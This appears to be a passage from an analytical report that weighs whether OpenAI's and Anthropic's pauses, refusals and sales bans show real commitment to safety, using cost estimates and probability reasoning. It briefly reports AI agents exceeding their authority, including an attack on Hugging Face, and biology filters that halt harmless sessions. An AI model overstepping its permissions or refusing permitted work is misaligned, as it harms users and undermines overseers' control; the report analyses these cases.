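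Baronchelli thought it odd that people debated OpenAI's decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes failed. If he is right, any competent company would have withheld the model, so the decision is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives. Agents work with their users' files and accounts, so a business whose agent exceeded its authority could lose data, and might then sue OpenAI and cancel its contract.

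A rough calculation also suggests that even an opportunistic developer would have cancelled the release of GPT-6.1. If releasing it unrepaired carried a 5% chance of another incident as serious as the Hugging Face attack, and such an incident would cost OpenAI $10 billion in customers, legal claims and market value, then avoiding that risk would be worth $0.5 billion. That is more than the middle estimate of the sales lost by cancelling.

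But the comparison with failing brakes may overstate how bad the model was. Jain's phrase suggests that it only narrowly fell short, and Baronchelli himself noted that OpenAI's published information did not show how likely it was to cause harm. Many customers would have welcomed a more persistent agent. OpenAI might have been able to sell GPT-6.1 with tighter limits on what it could access, and to blame any accident on users who relaxed them. The cancellation counts more in OpenAI's favour if the model was close to being good enough to sell.

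Condon reported that lawmakers and technical experts were pressing AI companies to slow down. President Trump, however, said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so OpenAI had no reason to expect the White House to order it to stop. The cancellation came one day before AI executives were due to meet the president and Altman was due to address OpenAI's annual conference for software developers. If OpenAI expected questions about rogue agents at both events, it could have seen an advantage in first announcing that it had stopped a model, but the conference would also have been a natural place to launch one.

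The incidents therefore put more pressure on OpenAI than the government did. OpenAI had attacked another company, even if unintentionally, and had to warn federal agencies about its agents' conduct. After that, continuing as before would have been reckless even for a developer that cared only about profit. Companies also deserve less credit for disclosing incidents because California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to report the critical ones. But OpenAI seems to have gone beyond the legal minimum. Before the September pause, it had published six other reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour and introduced a system for tracking and disclosing such cases.

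OpenAI's ban on internet access during frontier training may be better evidence than the pause of how much it values control over its models. The pause ended after four weeks, but the ban makes it harder to train web-using agents for as long as it lasts, because agents learn to use the web partly by practising on it. OpenAI can reduce this disadvantage by building imitation websites, and the ban also improves its security. One test would be whether OpenAI keeps the ban once a competitor's agents become noticeably better at using the web.

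Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a fault does not necessarily remove the fault, and that the improvement may not carry over to new situations. The release of GPT-6.2 in November shows that the new model satisfied OpenAI, but not whether the company had fixed the cause or how much harder it would have looked if the first repair had taken six months.

### Amodei's two calls to slow down

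In September, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) appeared on November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. It outlines a law that would require risk assessments and testing, and would block the training or deployment of models that became too capable for their safeguards.

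The law would also limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models with little human help. Amodei suggests making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next generation.

He does not call for a full stop in either essay. He describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, disagrees. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland argues for pausing research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate a slowdown with China.

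A company gives up little by calling for everyone to slow down, and as Bueno de Mesquita points out, even a firm that cares only about profit may want industry-wide rules. By September, Altman had also called for a slowdown. Since the leaders of both companies made the same request, it is not evidence that either company is more trustworthy than the other.

Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had considered speeding up a release only days after the first essay. If the report is right, Amodei may still have been sincere, since someone can favour a speed limit for everyone and think it pointless to slow down alone, which is close to his stated position. Considering an early release is also less serious than making one. But the report would be a reason to judge Anthropic's own restraint only by what the company then did, and not by the essay.

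### The six-week delay

The sequel presents several voluntary steps as showing that Anthropic believes in its proposals. The best known is a delay in pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "delayed the pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks", moving the start from November to January. The main aims were to better protect the model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

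Some coverage described this as a pause in releases. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) does so in its headline, although the article explains that Anthropic had pushed back training. The difference affects the cost, because a company that withholds a finished model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, loses sales immediately, while one that delays pretraining loses none until the model would have gone on sale. That may be many months later, and the company may catch up in the meantime.

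*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also made a separate decision to stop the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers for detecting misuse improved, which had delayed some launches. This may have cost Anthropic more than the pretraining delay, but estimating the cost would require the planned launch dates.

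In recent months Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams responsible for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running the models, to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several of the senior people who led its capabilities work.

Finally, Anthropic adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei described the policy as an experiment and said the wait might grow longer. The current wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one he wants Congress to impose.

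In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), by StanislavKrym, Amodei said that there had been no safety or security incident behind the delay, nor "a credible concern that such an incident had occurred". If this is true, it rules out the explanation that best fits OpenAI's pauses. But a developer could also delay a run because its computers were not ready, its lawyers advised it to, or it feared a future theft. Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which suggests that it had a lot of security work to do before creating a model that would be even more valuable to steal.

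### What the delay cost Anthropic

As a first estimate, if the next model would raise Anthropic's annualised sales of $81 billion by 15%, releasing it six weeks later would cost the company $1.4 billion in sales. The loss would be $0.5 billion if the model raised sales by 5%, and $2.8 billion if it raised them by 30%.

These figures rest on the assumption that a run that starts six weeks late produces a model six weeks late. But Lifland, using his group's model of AI progress, forecasts that the pretraining delay will set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. The forecast doesn't cover sales, but if the commercial delay were also three days, the middle estimate would fall from $1.4 billion to $0.1 billion.

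Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. That would be fair if Anthropic had stopped all its research. A pause also matters more if competitors keep going, and at least one showed no sign of slowing. The day before the essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap by its Gemini models, according to Constantin. OpenAI, however, had just lost four weeks of its own, and a pause puts a developer at less of a disadvantage when a close rival has recently had to pause too.

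Anthropic's delay looks small relative to the speed of its development. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that rate, a company that did no research for six weeks of the year would still make about 1.8 times as much progress as the year before.

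The cost of the staff transfers is harder to estimate. If 150 people moved and replacing each of them cost $1 million a year, the total would be $150 million a year, or about 0.2% of annualised sales. But few people have experience leading a frontier training run, and a company cannot replace them quickly at any salary, so indefinite transfers may well be the most expensive step in the essay. Part of the transferred staff's work will still serve Anthropic's commercial interests, because better security protects its most valuable property from theft and customers prefer models that follow instructions.

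The waiting period delays research only slightly for each model. If a new model would make Anthropic's research 20% faster than the previous one did, working with the old model for another 14 days would lose a little over two days of progress. These losses would add up if Anthropic kept to the rule as its models took over more of its research. In Lifland's forecasts, keeping to it throughout that period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The trial is therefore a more serious restraint than the six-week delay, but only if it continues, and Anthropic can end it without breaking its word because it promised only an experiment.

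Anthropic could also expect benefits to weigh against these costs. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared in mid-November that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with it in recent months. A visible concession could help it keep worried employees and answer its critics. It might also help with politicians. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) notes that power in Washington was about to shift and calls for restrictions on AI were growing.

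Amodei writes in the essay that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, and that customers and the media sometimes respond in a similar way. He presents this as a way to raise standards across the industry, and it may be one. It is also evidence that Anthropic's chief executive expects restraint to attract talented staff, a benefit that counts as a private gain in the earlier inequality.

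### The share price on November 30

Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. They had closed at $91.88 on the previous trading day, and 金融界's figures imply that the company was then worth about $1.2 trillion. The rise was therefore worth about $85 billion to shareholders.

The delay's net cost was negative only if the delay caused most of this rise, and there are good reasons to doubt that it did. If the delay alone had caused the rise, investors would have been willing to pay for it, and an opportunistic developer would have delayed its own next model as quickly as possible.

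Over the weekend, people in the industry had also exchanged rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat widely used encryption. On Monday, Reuters reported that the company was planning an announcement about post-quantum encryption, which aims to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, considered this the most important of the many causes of the rise in Anthropic's shares. 金融界 instead pointed to rumours that Anthropic's November revenue had beaten expectations. The Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares also gained 1.45% that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

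The size of the rise also depends on when it is measured. The shares were up 7% at the opening and 15.9% at the close, when they reached $106.45. Investors could read the essay all day, so its contents do not obviously explain why its apparent effect more than doubled.

Economists normally handle this problem with an event study. They estimate from a share's past behaviour how it would have moved on an ordinary day, then check whether the actual movement differed by an unusually large amount. Anthropic's shares had traded on only six days before the announcement, which is too few to make that estimate. The shares rose about 11% on the last of those days, a Friday, without any such announcement, so the 7% rise on Monday was not exceptional for this share.

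The cost of the delay would be hard to detect even with a perfect event study, because the middle estimate of $1.4 billion is only about 0.12% of Anthropic's market value, or 11 cents a share. The price could easily move that much between two trades. The rise shows at most that investors did not regard the delay as a disaster, and excitement about encryption could have hidden even a substantial loss.

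MarketWatch reported that Ygal Arounian, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, expected the delay to have no "material impacts" on revenue because investors already allow for short delays by Anthropic. He added that this could change if the delays grew longer. His comment is more useful than the rise in the share price because it supports the view that the gross cost was small without requiring an explanation of why the shares rose. Anthropic's executives could have made the same forecast before they decided, and their motives should be judged by what they expected.

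### A pause or a gap between training runs

Developers do not pretrain models continuously. They may spend months between runs on reinforcement learning, tests and preparation. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and be about to spend the time and computing power on later stages of their training. If so, Anthropic could describe an ordinary gap in pretraining as a sacrifice.

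Outsiders have little evidence for judging whether Anthropic delayed the run. Anthropic had not told them beforehand that a run would begin in November, and by November 30 the original start date had probably passed. Outsiders can at least notice when a product is missing, as with GPT-6.1. But from outside, a training run that has not begun looks the same as one that was never planned, and much like one that is secretly under way.

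Another reader, Jacob Young, replied that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that somebody would expose Anthropic if it were using the claim as cover to race ahead. Anthropic's employees have been willing to criticise it openly. Jacob Coxon, who resigned over safety concerns, spoke at the protest outside its headquarters. The company had also just sold shares to the public, so a false statement about its next product could lead to lawsuits from investors.

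How much this protects outsiders depends on the kind of deception. Suppose that Anthropic secretly began a large training run, that 200 employees knew, and that each independently had a 1% chance of revealing it. The chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87%

If Anthropic really was waiting but had only ever hoped to start in November, perhaps only ten people knew enough about the schedule to object. The chance that one of them would speak up falls to about 10%, and that person would have trouble proving anything, because plans change and colleagues remember them differently. So although the staff are a good safeguard against a secret run, they probably wouldn't expose an exaggerated description of an ordinary gap.

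A third reader, Afterimage, expected Amodei to be honest about the pause because lying would sacrifice Anthropic's reputation for a very minor gain, at least until superintelligence was only months away. This is a good reason to think the announced delay is real, but it doesn't show that Anthropic values safety for its own sake. An opportunistic developer would also be honest now, to build up trust it could use at a more valuable moment.

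Next time, Anthropic could remove much of the doubt by giving an outside auditor the planned date, size and location of a training run before deciding whether to delay it, and then letting the auditor check how it used the computers. The evaluators it has begun to give access similar to an employee's might be able to act as auditors.

### Comparing the two companies

OpenAI's restraint was more clearly forced than Anthropic's. Its agents had attacked one company and alarmed federal agencies, and the model it cancelled had a fault that would have worried customers. Anthropic reported no incident, and no government had ordered it to wait. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz repeats his view that circumstances sometimes force Anthropic's decisions. The public record does not establish whether they forced the six-week delay.

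Outsiders could verify more of OpenAI's account than of Anthropic's. The Education Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission commented on the incidents, and customers could see that GPT-6.1 was not released. But outsiders still had to take OpenAI's word for the four-week halt in training and for why the model failed. For Anthropic's delay, they had only the company's word for both the pause and the plan it interrupted.

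OpenAI probably also gave up more than Anthropic in the short run, since it stopped using its best models internally and withheld a product that was nearly ready. But it also avoided more harm, because another serious incident could have hurt it far more than the pause did. Anthropic gave up little by delaying, and the benefits it could expect in recruitment, security and politics may have fully made up for it. Its transfers of senior staff are the most likely exception.

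Suppose, for illustration, that an observer sees a 30% chance that the developer is committed, and thinks that 95% of committed developers and 80% of opportunistic ones would have cancelled GPT-6.1 after such incidents. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so the cancellation raises the observer's estimate to 34%. If the observer instead thought the model was good enough to sell, and that only half of opportunistic developers would have cancelled it, the estimate would rise to 45%.

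Suppose that 60% of committed developers in Anthropic's position would have delayed pretraining and announced it, that 30% of opportunistic ones would have done the same, and that another 15% of opportunistic ones would have announced an ordinary gap as a delay. The ratio is then 60 to 45, or about 1.3, which raises the estimate to 36%. If an auditor had confirmed that the delay was genuine, the ratio would be 60 to 30, or 2, and the estimate would rise to 46%. The announcement loses most of its value as a signal because nobody outside the company can check it.

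The difference between 34% and 36% is far smaller than the uncertainty in the guesses behind it, so these episodes give no reason to rank one company above the other. January could provide better evidence. If Anthropic begins pretraining on its new schedule, the cost will have been about what investors expected. If it decides its security or alignment is still inadequate and waits several more months while OpenAI and Google release stronger models, it will give up something an opportunistic developer would want to keep.

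## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The government responded by trying to cut the company off from every federal agency and defence contractor. Outsiders can examine this decision more closely than the training pauses because the dispute produced court records and three rivals also had contracts with the military.

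### The contract and the two limits

In July 2025, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements of the same size, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which is based on contracts the news site obtained through a lawsuit. All four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to fighting wars.

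Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic later gave them a special version with looser rules that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The rules still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

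In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei noted that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing, and argued that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life before the law adapted. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because current models are too unreliable. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, so Anthropic could drop this limit as the technology improves.

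Neither limit rules out using Claude in combat. According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in its bombardment of Iran, including to identify targets. The California court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits and could not directly see how the military used its model.

### The ultimatum

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might expose the government to spying or sabotage. He would also stop the company from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with it, or any other agency. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei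 refused on February 26 and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He pointed out that the two threats implied Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline. Hegseth then banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military. He made a formal determination on March 3, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

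### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one set of measures on March 26 and ruled it illegal on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon remained free to buy AI elsewhere. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

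The other case concerned a separate designation under a 2018 procurement law. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend it in April and upheld it by two votes to one on September 25. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for the department (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

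For now, Anthropic has avoided the general boycott but lost the military as a customer. In September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

### What Anthropic could expect to lose

The contract itself was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.5% of Anthropic's annualised sales at the end of February. An opportunistic developer might have given that up for a better reputation.

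But the boycott could have been ruinous. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with computing power and are also defence contractors, so a ban on all business with contractors could have deprived it of servers as well as customers. At the time, investors valued Anthropic at about $380 billion. If its executives saw a 1% chance that the boycott would destroy the company, the expected loss to shareholders from that risk was $3.8 billion. A 50% chance of losing $2 billion in sales under a narrower ban adds $1 billion, and the $0.2 billion contract brings the total to $5 billion.

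The probabilities are guesses, but Anthropic had been warned. Before the refusal, a senior official said the administration would make the company "pay a price", Scientific American reported. Anthropic's executives later said the designation could cost billions of dollars in lost business and reputational harm, according to CGTN (2026). They were asking courts for relief at the time, so they had an incentive to give a high figure. But in April, judges in Washington described the danger as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

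Anthropic might also have thought Hegseth was bluffing. He had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting, and his two threats were hard to reconcile. If the executives thought the ruinous boycott and the narrower ban were each a tenth as likely as in the first estimate, their expected loss would fall from $5 billion to about $0.7 billion.

Anthropic's conduct after February 27 is better evidence, because by then the company knew the threat was real. In its response to Hegseth's announcement, Anthropic said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position. The two sides kept exchanging emails until March 4, and the California court found that the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract and had told the company they were "very close". Anthropic could probably have ended the dispute by giving up the two limits, but it still refused, and no court helped it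 until three weeks later.

### What happened to sales

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from roughly $14 billion in February to $47 billion, according to Particle News. The Information put it at $19 billion at the end of February. If the $14 billion figure dates from the start of February, revenue grew by about 36% that month and then by about 35% a month until the end of May. The dispute therefore had no obvious effect on growth.

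A large effect could still be hidden in these totals. Between March and May, annualised revenue grew by about $0.3 billion a day, so losing $1 billion of it would have set the company back by only about three days. The totals also combine consumers with businesses, and they do not show how many people signed up for Claude because they admired the refusal or how many companies with government contracts stayed away.

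The executives could have foreseen some gains. Many customers dislike mass surveillance, and a public fight with the president was bound to attract attention. But most of the growth came from existing demand, which Anthropic would have had whether or not it signed. The company also could not have known on February 26 that a judge would step in a month later. That sales held up is therefore weak evidence that the company expected refusing to cost it little.

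Hegseth also remained hostile to Anthropic after the dispute. In June, when a government order forced Anthropic to switch off its two newest models, he posted that every passing day proved he had been right to expel the company, according to Fortune (2026). Nobody has shown that the dispute led to the order, but a company that depends on the government for export permissions has reason to fear a quarrel that outlasts the original contract.

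### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. Sam Altman later called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the deal includes Anthropic's two limits, a third against high-stakes automated decisions, and more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified work. The published wording, including additions made on March 2, is weaker than what Anthropic wanted but comes with more ways to check compliance.

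| | What Anthropic wanted | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in general | Most restrictions removed | "All lawful purposes" |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even if legal | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
| Weapons | No fully autonomous weapons at present | No independent control of weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires a human |
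| Checks on use | A contractual promise, with no direct view of use | OpenAI's own safety systems and security-cleared staff |

The weapons clause depends partly on the Pentagon's own policy. If that policy did not require human control in a particular case, the clause would not forbid using the model without it. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not loosen the contract's limits. It also says it supplies the model only through the cloud, while fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device. Cloud-only access is an obstacle, but a weapon with a reliable connection could take instructions from a distant server.

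The surveillance clause improved after criticism. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that officials could lawfully buy large amounts of personal data and have AI analyse it, a concern Amodei shared. The March 2 wording covers purchased data, and OpenAI said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that the word "intentional" still left a loophole. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, doubted that the contract excluded the NSA at all. Carson is not neutral, since he co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic.

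OpenAI has a fair argument that a weaker promise it can monitor may protect people better than a stronger one nobody can check. Outsiders can't yet judge how well the monitoring works. The Intercept obtained an amended contract, but the government had blacked out the entire section on system oversight. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that other documents showed the Pentagon asking for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon said that these were drafts and that the final contract had no such requirement.

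Google and xAI also signed agreements for classified work, but the government has not released their terms. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that xAI, like OpenAI, had accepted the Pentagon's demands. Hegseth told Amodei on February 24 that the other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of its limits, unless OpenAI raised them in the next three days.

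The three companies that signed were not necessarily opportunists. OpenAI may have sincerely believed that its technical controls were better, and it told the government that it opposed the designation of Anthropic. None of the three is known to have faced a comparable threat, so nobody knows how they would have responded to one. Their agreements show that Anthropic had a profitable alternative, since it could have accepted similar terms and defended them in public, as OpenAI did.

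### Whether a company should set such limits

The Pentagon's supporters have a serious argument that a military that builds a supplier's model into its operations needs to know the model will work when commanders need it. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion in Washington, said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute (a think tank close to Trump), Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier that takes the work while reserving control over lawful uses.

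Critics can also object on democratic grounds that voters can replace a president who misuses surveillance but have no say over who runs Anthropic. On this view, if the law permits too much, Congress should change it. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, should make military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He presented the limits as conditions on what his company would sell. His case for them is strongest where technology has moved faster than Congress, as with purchased data.

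The fear of sabotage has less support. Lin found that Anthropic had no back door into the deployed model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The Washington majority still thought an unpredictable model from a distrusted supplier was enough of a risk. Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic's two limits were wise. Someone who thinks the company should not have imposed them can still count the refusal as evidence that it keeps the limits it sets.

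### Why Anthropic refused

Anthropic said that dropping the limits would contradict its founding purpose. Its behaviour is consistent with that explanation, but also with several less noble motives.

One reason to refuse was the need to keep and attract staff. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in March. This suggests that the refusal appealed to the kind of people Anthropic wants to hire. Suppose that giving in would have driven away 50 senior researchers, each worth $20 million to the company. Avoiding that $1 billion loss would justify giving up a $200 million contract, or even accepting an expected loss of $0.7 billion, but not risking $5 billion.

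Amodei had also made it embarrassing to retreat. In January he published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against AI abuses by democratic governments, and on February 12 he discussed the subject with The New York Times. By late February, giving in would have damaged his credibility, an example of tying hands. This made refusing easier by comparison. But an opportunistic executive would have had little reason to commit himself so publicly during a negotiation, unless he thought the attention would make the Pentagon back down.

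The most plausible selfish explanation is that Anthropic misjudged the negotiation, believing the military needed Claude too much to carry out the threat. This could explain the refusal of February 26 but not why the company persisted after the designation. By then, however, Trump had said the government would never do business with Anthropic again, so the executives may have doubted that a concession would repair the damage.

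Some committed developers would have accepted OpenAI's terms in good faith, so suppose that 70% of committed developers would have refused and stood firm, compared with 20% of opportunistic ones. The likelihood ratio is then 3.5, which would raise the estimated probability that the developer is committed from 30% to 60%. If 35% of opportunistic developers would have held out, because they were proud or thought the danger was low, the probability would rise to 46%. That is still slightly above the central estimate for withholding Mythos, and well above the estimates for the autumn pauses if outsiders view those pauses sceptically.

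### Refusing a customer and stopping a model

The case is good evidence that Anthropic will keep a narrow usage limit when a powerful customer threatens it. It is weaker evidence about broader limits, because the company gave up most of its other restrictions during the same negotiation.

Halting a dangerous model would be a different test from refusing the Pentagon's terms. The Pentagon wanted to use a model that worked as intended, and Anthropic objected to the purpose or to the model's reliability in that role. A decision to halt would more likely concern a model that its own developers could not control.

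Refusing the Pentagon also differed commercially from holding back a new model, because Anthropic could keep selling the same models to everyone else. If a new model would raise Anthropic's October sales rate of $81 billion by 15%, holding it back would cost about $12 billion a year, some 120 times the annual value of the Pentagon contract. Competitors could also overtake Anthropic in the meantime. Anthropic refused the Pentagon even though Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers were available. Amodei, however, treats the presence of rivals as a reason not to stop development alone.

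The Pentagon also made the choice unusually clear by specifying the clause it wanted and the hour an answer was due. Evidence that a model is dangerous may build up gradually through ambiguous test results, with no deadline and no hostile official to unite the staff. Executives could keep asking for more tests while still selling the model, and outsiders might never learn that the company had faced a decision.

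An observer who only wants to know whether a developer would halt a profitable but dangerous model should therefore use a smaller likelihood ratio. If 60% of developers willing to halt would have refused the Pentagon's terms, compared with 40% of those unwilling, the ratio is 1.5. An observer who put the chance of a halt at 30% before the refusal would then raise it to about 39%.

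## Customers and uses turned away

The Pentagon dispute involved one customer, but developers also refuse whole groups of customers or ban certain uses of a model for everyone. Such rules can cost money for as long as they last. Anthropic has barred companies under Chinese control and restricted what Claude will do in biology, and the Chinese developer Moonshot has removed hacking material from a model's training. These measures mainly address misuse by people and governments rather than loss of control over a model.

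### Companies under Chinese control

By 2025, companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran already could not buy Anthropic's services, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Chinese groups could still get access through subsidiaries abroad, and The Decoder, a technology news site, cited a Financial Times report that a growing number were operating from Singapore. On September 4, 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever the organisation operates.

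An Anthropic executive put the ban's effect on revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). If that means $250 million a year, the ban cost at least two and a half times the value of the Pentagon contract. That was also more than 1.8% of Anthropic's sales at the time, since annualised sales had reached only about $14 billion by the following February. If the barred companies would have continued to account for 1.8% of sales as Anthropic grew, the loss would have reached about $1.4 billion a year by October 2026.

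The real loss is probably smaller. When Anthropic is short of servers, it can sell the computing power it saves to other customers. Some barred companies also seem to have kept buying through fraudulent accounts, which Anthropic later accused three Chinese developers of using.

Protection against copying could have offset much of the loss. Anthropic warned in its announcement that the companies it was barring could use distillation to improve their own models and then compete with American firms. The Decoder listed ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the groups the ban might affect, and all three develop AI models. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion at the time, according to the Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Protecting 0.14% of that value from imitators would have covered the ban's first-year cost.

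But Anthropic had reason to doubt that a ban would stop determined copiers, since it complained in the announcement that Chinese companies were getting around the existing restrictions. In July 2026 the US government accused Moonshot of covertly copying an Anthropic model to develop Kimi K3, according to the OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026).

Anthropic could also hope for political favour. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) noted that Amodei had publicly called for technological sanctions on China, and Anthropic's announcement repeated its support for strong export controls. Selling to Chinese groups' foreign subsidiaries would have undermined that message. Any favour Anthropic won did not stop the Trump administration from trying to cut it off less than six months later, but the company could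 not have known that in September.

OpenAI also did not offer ChatGPT in China, but TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) called Anthropic's ban the first public move by a major American AI company to block customers because of who owned them.

A committed developer might still have decided against such a ban. Someone who worries about a race between the United States and China could reasonably think that cutting commercial ties makes it worse. Suppose that half of committed developers in Anthropic's position would have adopted the ban, and 35% of opportunistic ones. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.4, which raises the estimated probability that the developer is committed from 30% to 38%. Adopting the ban is evidence of concern about authoritarian governments' use of AI, which only partly overlaps with concern about safety.

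### Safeguards that also block biologists

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter protections to keep the model from helping people make chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic, 2025). Vaccine researchers and would-be attackers may ask the same questions, so a filter that reliably stops the attackers will also stop some of the researchers.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic reported that such filters raised the refusal rate in a random sample of 5,000 Claude conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, which would be $237 million a year for a developer that spends $1 billion a year on serving a model. The refusal figure understates the burden on biologists, because few of the sampled users are likely to be doing biology.

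Anthropic accepted many more false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The company had found in tests that the model could significantly help someone trying to build a biological weapon, so it used a filter to send almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Some users' sessions stopped in the middle of harmless tasks, and the filter became a running joke, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*.

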